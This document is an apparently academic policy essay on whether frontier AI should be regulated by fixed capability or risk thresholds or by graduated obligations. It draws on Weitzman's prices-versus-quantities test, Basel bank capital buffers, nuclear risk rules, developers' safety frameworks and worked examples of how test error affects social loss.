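*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) sets out economists' standard test for choosing between a limit and a charge. A regulator that wants a firm to produce more of something good, such as clean air, can order a fixed amount, or it can set a price per unit and let the firm decide how much to produce. The two methods would give the same result if the regulator knew every cost and benefit, but it has to choose before it knows the firm's costs. An order fixes the amount but not the cost. Under a price, the amount depends on the firm's costs, because the firm produces until one more unit would cost it more than the price.

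For AI, the good is protection from a dangerous model. Its marginal cost is what one more unit of protection costs the developer, and marginal harm is the extra damage from having one unit less. Weitzman's formula gives the advantage of the price over the limit:

Δ = σ² / 2C″ + σ²B″ / 2C″²

σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive because each further unit costs more than the last. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit of protection. It is negative, and its size shows how steeply marginal harm rises as protection falls.

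The first term is the saving from letting the firm protect less when protection turns out to be expensive and more when it is cheap. The second is the loss from letting the amount of protection vary, which grows as marginal harm gets steeper. The limit does better than the price when marginal harm is steeper than marginal cost, and worse when it is less steep.

A numerical example shows how much the slopes matter. The regulator expects 100 units of protection to be right. It expects the 100th unit to cost $10 million, and each unit near that level to cost $1 million more than the one before. It can order 100 units or charge $10 million for each missing unit. Every unit then turns out to cost $5 million more than expected. Under the charge, the developer stops at 95 units.

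| | Steep harm (rises $4 million per missing unit) | Gentle harm (rises $0.25 million per missing unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount, given the true cost | 99 units | 96 units |
| Loss under the limit (100 units) | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Loss under the charge (95 units) | $40 million | $0.6 million |

When harm rises steeply, the higher cost justifies giving up only one unit, but the developer gives up five. When harm rises gradually, the limit makes the developer pay for four units that aren't worth their cost.

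Weitzman's examples of steep harm include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and an emergency airlift in which too few planes would mean disaster. He thinks it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in such cases. A model that supplies the last missing step in making a pathogen would fit this pattern. But the test depends on slopes that nobody has measured for AI, so regulators can use it to decide what to look for but not which instrument to use.

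Prices gain an advantage where many producers have independent costs, because a single price shifts the work to those with the lowest costs. Frontier AI has few developers and they use similar methods, so that advantage is probably small. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, extends the test to pollution that crosses borders. He finds that each jurisdiction should still compare the slopes of its own marginal benefit and cost if their uncertainties are independent.

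In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about harm favours neither a limit nor a charge, as long as errors about harm are unrelated to errors about cost, so gates need more support than the common argument that nobody knows how dangerous an AI model is. If harm and cost tend to be high together, a limit works better than a charge, because a charge lets the firm cut back on safeguards just when they are most valuable. Harm and cost may well be linked in this way for AI, since an unexpectedly capable model could be both more dangerous and harder to safeguard.

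This result compares a limit with a single flat price, but a graduated obligation can have a rate that rises with the risk, which weakens the result as a defense of gates. Weitzman acknowledges the possibility of a whole schedule of prices, but sets it aside because complicated signals are costly. In the steep case above, suppose the charge starts at $10 million per missing unit and rises by $4 million with each one. The developer then stops at 99 units, which is exactly right. Steep harm is therefore a better argument against a flat charge than against a well-designed rising one. However, the regulator has to know the shape of the whole harm curve to design a rising charge, and only roughly where the steep part begins to set a limit.

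### A line that outsiders can check

A gate also requires less information about each model. A supervisor applying a gate at 50 only has to know whether a model scores above or below 50, so a crude test is enough for a model that scores about 20. A continuous charge requires an accurate figure for every model. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, whose pollution seeps into the ground where nobody can meter it. An inspector can still check whether a mine uses the required technology.

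In *The $100 Billion Question*, Andrew Haldane (2010), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, treats capital requirements as a tax on risk and compares them with outright prohibitions. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from most securities business in the United States, ran to 17 pages. Basel II, the capital standard that brought in internal models for credit risk, took 15 years to produce and ran to many thousands of pages. Haldane credits Glass-Steagall with more than half a century free of significant systemic events, and notes that the 2008 crisis overwhelmed Basel II almost as soon as it was introduced. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of prohibition, because the 1933 law also created federal deposit insurance, which helped to stop bank runs.

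Advocates of AI thresholds put more weight on deciding early. Once a company has a finished model and a launch date, it has a strong incentive to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that setting a threshold beforehand makes such motivated reasoning harder. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, adds that early thresholds leave time to build safeguards that may be slow to prepare. It also warns that safety decisions may become ad hoc without them.

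A sliding scale can also be set in advance, as Kolber's fine of $10 per mile per hour shows, so this part of the argument supports commitment but not gates in particular. The remaining advantage of gates is that outsiders need less precise measurements to enforce them.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

That advantage depends on defining the threshold by something people can measure. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. American aviation guidance, for example, allows a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

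As Koessler and colleagues argue, risk thresholds are in principle better than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. They also use common units, such as expected deaths, so a company can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. Capability thresholds set separately for each danger may tolerate far more risk in one area than in another. They can also be too strict if they ignore that harm is unlikely, for instance because criminals have no access to the model.

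AI has had too few accidents for anyone to estimate their probability reliably. Choosing an acceptable probability is no easier, because in other industries the accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces how a capability could lead to harm and estimates the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without stronger safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding about a release. Until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should "inform" such decisions, not determine them. The Frontier Model Forum likewise calls capability thresholds a compromise, because they are closer to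 harm than training compute is and easier to measure than risk.

The survey by Schuett and colleagues found similar caution among experts. The team, from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were other AI researchers. About 44% took part, and fewer than 120 answered most of the later questions. These were some of the average scores:

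| Statement | Average (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Crossing a capability threshold should lead to additional safeguards | 1.23 |
| Companies should pause if they cross a capability threshold and lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to deploy | 0.79 |
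| Crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

Respondents strongly supported thresholds as a trigger for more safeguards, but they were evenly balanced on an automatic ban based on estimated risk. They were much firmer about red lines, meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and gave a rating of 1.27 to pausing development when a model crosses one. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and it acknowledges that its questions may have implied that they were. The results therefore show what kind of threshold these experts want, but not whether they prefer gates to graduated obligations.

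### When cases have no order

A graduated obligation assumes that someone can rank cases by risk. The legal scholar Leo Katz and the economist Alvaro Sandroni deny that this is generally possible for the hard cases that reach courts. A court finds that a killing was self-defence or that it wasn't, and a defendant whose claim is 60% convincing isn't partly acquitted. Kolber sees much of this bumpiness as needless. In *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021), Katz and Sandroni answer that when a concept depends on several criteria at once, the cases in the middle have no order for a graded rule to follow.

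They borrow an example from the philosopher Timothy Endicott. A thousand people scattered around Hyde Park might be a borderline crowd, and so might six people shouting angrily outside a government building. If a seventh person joins the six, that group becomes more of a crowd. If the two groups had been tied before, the seven should now rank above the thousand, but there is no good reason to say that they do. The number of people and their density both matter, and nothing determines how much of one makes up for less of the other.

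Indices have the same problem. Following the philosopher Larry Temkin, Katz and Sandroni consider a population of 1,000 people, all rich except one, in which the rich become poor one at a time until only one rich person is left. They find plausible arguments that inequality falls throughout, rises throughout, rises and then falls, or stays the same. Single scores for AI risk are open to the same objection. One model might give slight help to thousands of hackers, and another might give substantial help to a few trained biologists. Mehta's ECAR would give each model a single score, but an equally defensible formula could reverse their order. Each developer could then lobby for the formula that favors its own model.

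The argument is strong against a single overall score but weaker against graduated obligations in general. A regulator could tighten cyber monitoring as cyber ability rises and biological filters as biological ability rises, without comparing the two. American courts do something similar when they divide damages by each party's share of the fault. A gate doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone still has to decide which side a disputed model falls on, and a developer can lobby over that decision too. Katz and Sandroni accept that in a hard case it may be indeterminate which of two answers is right.

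### Who can move the line

A fixed limit resists bargaining only while none of the bargaining parties can change it. Weitzman notes that where an executive agency sets prices and the legislature sets quantities, prices may be more flexible but also more exposed to special interests. Legislatures also yield to special interests, though more slowly. Haldane recounts that the McFadden Act of 1927 confirmed an effective ban on national banks branching across state lines, partly because small banks lobbied for it. Large banks later convinced politicians that the restrictions cost too much. Congress largely lifted the branching ban in 1994 and revoked Glass-Steagall's restrictions in 1999. Between 1990 and 2007, the three largest American banks' share of the industry's assets rose from 10% to 40%.

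Those lines held for half a century because changing them took legislation. AI developers can revise their own thresholds by publishing a new version of a policy, and some have done so. Schuett and colleagues' respondents gave their lowest score, −1.43, to the idea that companies alone should set thresholds. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and affected people (1.08). Gates are therefore hard to bargain over mainly when the law or a body outside the developer's control sets them.

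### Paying while the danger remains

A bank that wants to make a riskier loan can hold more capital and go ahead. Under Chatwell's proposal, a developer could similarly set aside a third of its revenue and deploy a model that nobody can verify. A developer facing a gate doesn't have that option. In the procedure that Koessler and colleagues describe from other industries, a company whose estimated risk is above the threshold has to add safety measures and estimate the risk again, and it can proceed only when the estimate no longer exceeds the threshold.

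In theory, a high enough charge would have the same effect, because no company would pay it. Haldane's figures suggest why regulators may be unable to set one. He puts the present value of the world output lost in the 2008 crisis at $60–200 trillion. If such a crisis came every 20 years, banks would have to pay more than $1.5 trillion a year to cover the cost, but the largest global banks were together worth only about $1.2 trillion. He acknowledges that banks were not solely to blame, which would lower the bill. Still, for harm on that scale, any charge that companies can afford may be too small to deter them. Haldane also expects banks to respond to any capital buffer by taking risks just beyond what it covers, since the state will bear some of the loss.

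This is a serious objection to financial charges, but it is much weaker against access limits and monitoring, because a developer can't pay to be excused from them. With gates, the danger is that a developer can pass with safeguards that exist but don't work well enough, as the gaps in GPT-6 Astra's monitoring illustrate.

A single gate also doesn't require a developer to reduce risk further once it has met the gate's requirements. Many industries address this by setting two risk thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such thresholds, operators generally have to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Critics call the standard vague, but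 Schuett and colleagues' respondents favoured something like it for AI (0.90). Operators then have a reason to keep reducing risk below the upper threshold, and they still can't pay to exceed it.

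## The case for combining gates with graduated obligations

The British nuclear rules combine a gate with a graduated obligation by setting a hard upper limit on risk and imposing a duty to keep reducing risk below it. Supporters of a similar arrangement for AI argue that gates rule out risks that no firm should be able to pay to take, and that graduated obligations give firms a reason to reduce risk in the range where gates have no effect.

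The combination may also make a gate easier to use. A regulator whose only option is to close a bank or stop a release will hesitate, because a mistake would do great damage. Milder measures taken earlier give the firm time to correct itself and leave a record that helps justify a harsher measure later. Mehta's mix of gradual buffers and abrupt triggers is one example, and bank rules have worked similarly since the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis.

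### One bank under three rules

Suppose a bank has $6.6 billion of common equity and $3.6 billion of other qualifying capital, mostly long-term bonds that absorb losses if the bank gets into trouble. Using its own models, the bank estimates its risk-weighted assets at $76 billion.

The first rule is the hard minimum of 4.5% for common equity. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* also sets broader minimums of 6% and 8%, which some of the bonds can help to meet. This bank has common equity of 8.7% by its own calculation, and I assume it meets the broader minimums too.

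The buffer is another 2.5% above the minimum, also in common equity. A bank whose ratio falls below 7% can keep lending as before, but the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* limits the share of earnings it can pay out in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. At 8.7%, this bank could pay out everything it earned.

The third rule, the output floor, changes that. Under the regulators' standard weights the same bank has $140 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the floor doesn't let it use a figure below 72.5% of that, which is $101.5 billion. (The asset figures come from the Basel Committee's own example.) The bank's ratio drops from 8.7% to 6.5%, although it has neither lost money nor made a new loan. It is now inside the buffer and must retain 40% of its earnings. With $1 billion of earnings, its limits at different levels of common equity would be:

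| Common equity | Share of $101.5 billion | Most the bank may pay out |
|---|---|---|
| $7.2 billion | 7.1% | No limit |
| $6.6 billion | 6.5% | $600 million |
| $6.0 billion | 5.9% | $400 million |
| $5.4 billion | 5.3% | $200 million |
| $4.8 billion | 4.7% | Nothing |
| $4.5 billion | 4.4% | Bank has breached the minimum |

The first step is the largest, since a bank that slips just below 7% loses the right to pay out $400 million and each later step blocks another $200 million. Even so, the Basel Committee meant the limits near the top of the buffer to be mild, because it wanted banks to draw on the buffer in bad times and not treat 7% as a new minimum. It also didn't want banks to stay in the buffer in good times to win business from competitors, so supervisors can limit how long a bank remains there.

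Because of the floor, this bank's capital requirement would be the same whether its models estimated its risk-weighted assets at $60 billion or $100 billion. The requirement still rises with risk, but only as measured by the regulators' cruder weights.

The Basel Committee's timetable sets the floor at 65% in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 72.5% from 2028, though national timetables differ. On that schedule the bank's ratio would be 7.3% in 2026 and 6.7% in 2027, so it would enter the buffer only because the rule had changed. During the transition, supervisors may cap the increase in risk-weighted assets at 25% of the modelled figure. With that cap, the bank would have risk-weighted assets of $95 billion in 2027 and a ratio of 6.9%, still slightly too low to avoid the limits.

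When credit grows too fast across an economy, regulators can also raise the buffer by up to 2.5 percentage points, usually with up to a year's notice, and they can remove the increase immediately in a downturn. For the largest US banks, a buffer that depends on stress-test results replaces the fixed 2.5%. A year's notice would be too long for AI, because a developer may release several models in that time.

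### Warning levels below an AI threshold

The nearest AI counterpart to the buffer is a warning level below the main threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) planned a "safety buffer" of this kind in the first version of its framework. The second version introduced an alert threshold to flag models that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, a set of lower levels for some risk areas. The alert level already provides information that a single threshold would not. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documentation reports that the model reached the alert level for cyberattacks.

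Other developers use tiers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares several sets of them, including Microsoft's three levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model is at Medium if it gives a specialist with a doctorate some help with a known weapon. It is at High if it gives such a specialist meaningful help with a new weapon, or gives someone with a general science education meaningful help with a known one. It is at Critical if it helps the specialist develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes a known one much easier for people with little skill to develop. The Frontier Model Forum notes that tiers like these trigger action well before the risk becomes intolerable.

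A bank whose capital has fallen into its buffer can look up the consequence in a table, whereas a developer whose model sets off an alert mostly decides for itself what to do next. Under its second framework, for example, Google DeepMind might put deployment on hold if the available safeguards looked inadequate, but it didn't commit to doing so every time.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a tighter arrangement taken from other high-risk industries. A developer picks a measurable indicator of risk and a measurable indicator of how well its safeguards work, then pairs the levels. If the first indicator reaches a set level, the second must reach the matching one, and if it can't, the developer pauses. With invented numbers, a schedule for cyberattacks might look like this:

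| Model's success rate on attack tests | Share of forbidden requests that safeguards must block |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 80% |
| 20–40% | 95% |
| 40–60% | 99% |
| Above 60% | No public release |

The first three rows form a graduated obligation, and the last is a gate. An outsider with access to the tests could check every row.

Stelling and colleagues add that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. OpenAI counts doubtful cases as over the threshold. It also treats the best performance its testers obtain in a single round as a lower bound, because better tools may later draw more out of the same model. But a margin must be measured from a defined level, and when Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers, all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

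### Access that narrows as capability rises

A developer can also open the gate to some users before others. Anthropic runs filters against chemical and biological weapons on its most capable models, and it exempts some trusted users from those filters. A vaccine researcher could then get help that the public can't. Because everyone uses the same model, the developer has to judge the user as well as the capability.

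Toh and Jain's proposal for tiered access, from autumn 2026, has a ceiling on capability with a sloping limit on access beneath it. Toh and Jain write the two rules as:

C ≤ C_max

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

C is the system's capability, and nobody should build or deploy a system above C_max. X is the breadth of access, from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone. B is the highest value of X allowed. It falls or stays the same as capability, autonomy (A) or the stakes of the system's field of use (D) rise, and it rises or stays the same as demonstrated safety (S) improves. B reaches zero at C_max.

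A fixed ceiling on AI capabilities and a limit that rises with vetting each fill a gap left by the other. If the ceiling were the only rule, anyone could obtain any capability below it, including some that are harmless in most hands but dangerous in a few. The graduated limit alone would let vetted organisations run systems that nobody should run.

An evaluator would rate a system separately on capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, and the highest of the four ratings would place it in one of the proposal's three tiers. A tutoring program would start in Tier 1, but if it had the capability of a Tier 2 system, it would move to Tier 2. If it could also act for long periods with delegated authority, it would move towards Tier 3, the most restricted.

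Taking the highest rating avoids a problem that Katz and Sandroni found in single scores, because nobody has to decide how much autonomy offsets how much capability. But a system just below the Tier 3 line on all four ratings gets lighter treatment than one barely over the line on a single rating, though the first may well be more dangerous. Toh and Jain also give no formula for B and no value for C_max, so their paper describes the structure of a combined rule but not how strict it should be. They expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish theirs regardless.

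### Anthropic's regulatory ladder

In February 2026, Anthropic promised concrete proposals for applying the same idea to legislation through a "regulatory ladder", meaning policies that scale with increasing risk. Its May 2026 roadmap outlined the levels. Today's frontier models, according to Anthropic, need transparency and basic oversight. More capable ones would need more rigorous external testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government oversight. At the top level, regulation might resemble that of nuclear energy or finance. The roadmap didn't specify which abilities would move a model from one level to the next.

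On 8 July, Anthropic announced that its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, had fulfilled the goal. But the framework's obligations are barely graduated. Anthropic (2026) recommends a single threshold, which covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Every company above the threshold would have essentially the same duties: to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results, report incidents, protect its models and engage an independent evaluator.

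The grading is mainly in enforcement. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with a company's revenue. If a company's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards, an agency might fine it, stop it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict the ones already in use. Anthropic also suggests that governments could start with lighter powers and strengthen them as models improve, so some of the steps would come from future legislation.

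A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October set a much higher gate. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) reported that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after similar complaints from safety advocates. The dispute shows a risk in combined designs, because a high gate gives little protection if the milder obligations below it are missing.

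More obligations are being proposed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the whole frontier. Anthropic has set itself deadlines of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on embedded evaluators and 15 January 2027 for one on the pace of development, or an explanation of why it won't publish one. None of these documents so far contains a schedule matching levels of risk to legal duties.

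### How far AI laws grade their duties

Existing laws mostly increase developers' obligations in one or two large steps, usually based on size. Under the EU AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models have basic duties such as documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model.

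California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The main duties in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also apply only to the largest developers.

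Finer grading appears only in documents that developers write. A company can show compliance with the EU Act by signing its code of practice and supplying a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the code, has risk tiers with safeguards for each, and separate trigger points for light and full evaluations. An AI developer proposes its own tiers, whereas bank regulators wrote the table of payout limits themselves.

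Like the output floor, the compute thresholds apply whatever risk estimate the developer reaches. But the floor guarantees a minimum amount of capital, while these laws mainly require testing and disclosure. A developer that concludes its model is harmless still has to publish a framework, but the law doesn't require a minimum set of misuse filters. If regulators want to borrow one part of the bank rules, requiring a minimum level of safeguards would fill the largest gap.

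### More lines to dispute

Each added step creates another threshold that developers can dispute and somebody has to audit. OpenAI's legal framework already has six, two each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the company's new lower level for weapons differs from its critical level only in describing the harm as "significant" instead of "severe". The company defines neither word, so two evaluators who agree on what a model can do might still place it on different levels.

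Anthropic's experience suggests that evidence won't always settle such disputes. The company found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, the company has more powerful models. If there were more levels, the evidence would be ambiguous for more models.

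Bank rules have also produced disputes. Under one literal reading of the buffer rule, a bank slightly below the top of the buffer could have paid out 60% of its earnings, while a bank slightly above it could have paid out almost nothing, because the payment itself would have taken it into the buffer. The Basel Committee had to clarify that only the capital ratio before the payment counts.

Yet the extra steps add little work for bank supervisors, because every row of the table depends on the same ratio. Once an auditor has checked it, four more thresholds need no further measurement. Tiers defined by written descriptions of different abilities need new evidence at each threshold. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to Microsoft's three weapons levels than to a schedule like the cyberattack one above, where a single test score determines the row. The weakness of that schedule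 is that it works only if the score measures the danger.

An added line can even reduce the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer produces 20 versions of a model in a year, and that a full evaluation costs $2 million and a quick test costs $50,000. Fully evaluating every version would cost $40 million. If the developer runs the quick test on every version first and only five cross its alert level, the total is $11 million. The alert level can be fairly rough, because a false alarm leads only to more testing, but it has to be low enough to catch the dangerous versions. The saving disappears if every version crosses it, which Anthropic's quick biology tests suggest can happen. The developer would then spend $41 million and need a harder test.

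More steps also give companies more requirements to ask regulators to loosen. US regulators can change how much capital a bank needs by changing the required ratio or the way risk-weighted assets are calculated. Since 2025 they have finalised cuts to some ratios and proposed changes to the calculation, which together would reduce required capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*. An AI schedule with a dozen adjustable levels would invite similar loosening. Legislators could limit this by writing the gate and a minimum set of safeguards into law and letting a regulator adjust only the steps in between.

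## What a small assessment error costs under each design

Charges, gates and mixtures of the two all depend on estimates that will be somewhat wrong. A small error matters much less to the firm under a charge than at a gate, as Kolber's case for smooth rules implies. For society, the difference between the two designs is often much smaller.

### One loan and one model

Suppose a bank lends $100 to a company whose true chance of defaulting within a year is 1%, but the bank's model puts it at 0.75%. In a table the Basel Committee published in 2004, this error lowers the risk weight of a corporate loan from 92% to 83%. The table assumes that the bank loses 45% of the loan in a default. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach* now sets that loss at 40%, which reduces the two weights to 82% and 74%. The error then lowers required capital from $6.56 to $5.89, so understating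 the default probability by a quarter reduces the capital by about a tenth.

Suppose a release gate requires stronger safeguards for any AI model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous ability. The test's random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 5 points of the model's true level. A test with 100 independent questions has roughly this much error when a model gets half of them right.

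A model with a true score of 52 is 0.4 standard deviations above the threshold, so it will score below 50 about 34% of the time and be entirely exempt from the requirement. A model with a true score of 60 is two standard deviations above the threshold and will be exempt about 2% of the time. The gate is therefore reliable for models well above the threshold but only slightly better than chance for those just above it.

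### What the developer gains and what society loses

The cost of wrongly exempting a model from stronger safeguards depends on how much harm they would have prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards cost $300 million per model in engineering, delay and lost sales. They prevent $300 million of expected harm for a model with a risk score of 50, and another $10 million for each point above that. The threshold then belongs at 50, where the safeguards prevent exactly as much harm as they cost.

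If a model truly at 52 scores 49, its developer saves $300 million and the public bears an extra $320 million of expected harm, a net loss of $20 million. The developer's saving is 15 times the net loss, so it has a strong reason to care about a few points on the test. The bank gains far less from its error. If a dollar of equity costs the bank five cents a year more than a dollar of debt, the missing capital saves it about three cents a year.

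In the net figure, a dollar the developer saves offsets a dollar of harm to someone else. The people harmed could reasonably object to that, so a small net loss doesn't make the error fair.

Rule-makers can also choose how much changes at the threshold. Kolber gives the example of a jury that wrongly convicts someone of murder instead of manslaughter. If manslaughter carries up to ten years and murder eleven years to life, a judge who thinks the case was borderline can impose eleven years, and the error may add only one year to the sentence. He adds that the verdict itself may sway the judge towards a longer sentence. A release gate could work the same way if the first consequence of crossing it were mild, but it would then protect less against a model whose risk the test had underestimated.

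### Why a small bias costs society little

The $20 million example is one case of a general result. Let x be a model's true level of danger and T the threshold. Near T, the net benefit of stronger safeguards (the harm they prevent minus what they cost) is approximately

k × (x − T)

where k is the amount by which the net benefit grows with each point. At T itself the net benefit is zero, because that is where a well-placed threshold lies.

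Now suppose the test has a bias and understates every model's level by b points. Models with true levels between T and T + b escape the safeguards. If developers produce n models per point of the scale, n × b models escape. The loss is close to zero for a model just past T and k × b for a model at T + b, so it averages k × b / 2. Multiplying the number of models by the average loss gives

social loss = n × k × b² / 2

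The loss depends on the square of the bias because a larger bias lets through more models and also lets through worse ones. With one model per point and the figures above:

| Bias | Models that escape | Developers save | Extra harm to the public | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | $600 million | $620 million | $20 million |
| 4 points | 4 | $1,200 million | $1,280 million | $80 million |
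| 8 points | 8 | $2,400 million | $2,720 million | $320 million |

A continuous charge produces the same pattern for a similar reason. If the charge leads a developer to adopt the best amount of safeguards, the last unit prevents only as much harm as it costs, so losing it does almost no damage, but each further unit lost does more. Suppose each point of bias removes one unit of safeguards, and the gap between a unit's benefit and its cost widens by $1 million with each unit lost. A bias of b points then costs $(b²/2) million per model. For 20 models, that is $40 million at 2 points and $160 million at 4.

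Here the charge does worse than the gate because the bias weakens the safeguards on all 20 models instead of only those near the threshold. Different numbers could reverse this result. The comparison also omits a drawback that the gate has even when the test is perfect. A model at 49 gets no extra safeguards, even if a moderate amount would be best for it.

The cost of random error follows the same formula, with the variance in place of the squared bias. A standard deviation of 5 points costs 1 × 10 × 25 / 2 = $125 million at the gate, more than six times the cost of a 2-point bias. If a test has both kinds of error, the total cost is the sum of the two.

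### How wide a safety margin should be

A developer can guard against underrated models by acting below the threshold. If it strengthens safeguards whenever a model scores 42 or more, it will catch many more dangerous models, and many more harmless ones:

| True level | Chance of stronger safeguards, acting from 50 | Acting from 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 34% |
| 45 | 16% | 73% |
| 52 | 66% | 98% |
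| 60 | 98% | Almost 100% |

The margin reduces the chance of missing a model truly at 52 from 34% to about 2%. But it also means that a model truly at 45, which doesn't need the safeguards, gets them 73% of the time. With one model a year at each point, misses fall from about two a year to roughly one every nine years, while false alarms rise from two a year to eight.

Under the assumptions of the previous example, the margin raises the yearly loss from $125 million to $445 million, because it works like an 8-point bias towards caution and adds the square of that bias, 64, to the variance of 25. If harm rises gently through the threshold, acting early on safe models loses as much as acting late on dangerous ones, so the best margin is zero.

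A margin is worthwhile when a miss is more harmful than a false alarm. Suppose all misses are equally harmful, all false alarms are equally harmful, and all true levels were equally likely before the test. A model that scores exactly 42 has a 5.5% chance of a true level of 50 or above. At that score, acting and not acting have equal expected harm if a miss is about 17 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio may be far too low for a model that could help cause a pandemic, and too high for one that makes fraud slightly easier.

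People will also disagree about the ratio. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, says that when setting the thresholds that trigger an audit, some stakeholders would rather tolerate unnecessary audits, and others would rather let some dangerous systems escape scrutiny.

Better measurement eases the trade-off. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points instead of 5, a developer that acted at scores of 47 or above would miss a model truly at 52 only 2% of the time and would act on the model at 45 only 21% of the time. Halving the random error takes four times as many independent questions or trials, which is cheap for multiple-choice tests but very expensive for laboratory trials.

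### When small errors become expensive

The reassuring result depends on the threshold being in the right place. If the right threshold is 50 but the policy sets it at 60, the ten models in between fall below it even when the test is unbiased, at a cost of $500 million. A 2-point bias moves the effective threshold to 62 and raises the loss to $720 million, so the bias adds $220 million, compared with $20 million at a well-placed threshold. Overstating every model's danger by 2 points would instead save $180 million. A charge that is too low everywhere has the same weakness, because the first unit of safeguards lost is already worth more than it costs.

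Some AI thresholds are probably set far from where they should be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive them from expected harm, calculated as the number of attacks, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage from a success. For cyberattacks, it starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a regulator set the threshold at $1 billion of added harm a year, a model would reach it by increasing cybercrime by 0.2% on the central estimate. The figure would be 1% at the low end of the interval and 0.1% at the high end, so the threshold varies tenfold before anyone has tested a model. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number.

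They also compare the wording of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks, which describe roughly the same degree of cyber harm. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. At least one threshold must then be in the wrong place for that model.

Small errors also cause large losses if harm itself jumps at the threshold. Suppose a model at 50 supplies the last missing step in making a weapon, which adds $1 billion of expected harm at once. A 2-point bias lets two such models through and adds just over $2 billion of expected harm. Halving the bias now only halves the loss, because even a model barely past the threshold does great damage. A continuous charge would require only slightly more protection at 50 than at 49, so it would fail even with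 a perfect test. A gate with a wide margin suits this case much better.

The result is least useful when there are only a few very large decisions. Koessler and colleagues point out that much of the risk from AI could come from a small number of choices, such as whether to start a large training run or release a particular model. If developers produced one model for every ten points of the scale, a 2-point bias would have a 20% chance of letting one through, and the expected loss would be only $2 million. That average is a fair guide when the worst outcome is a $20 million loss, but a poor one when a single wrong release could do irreversible damage.

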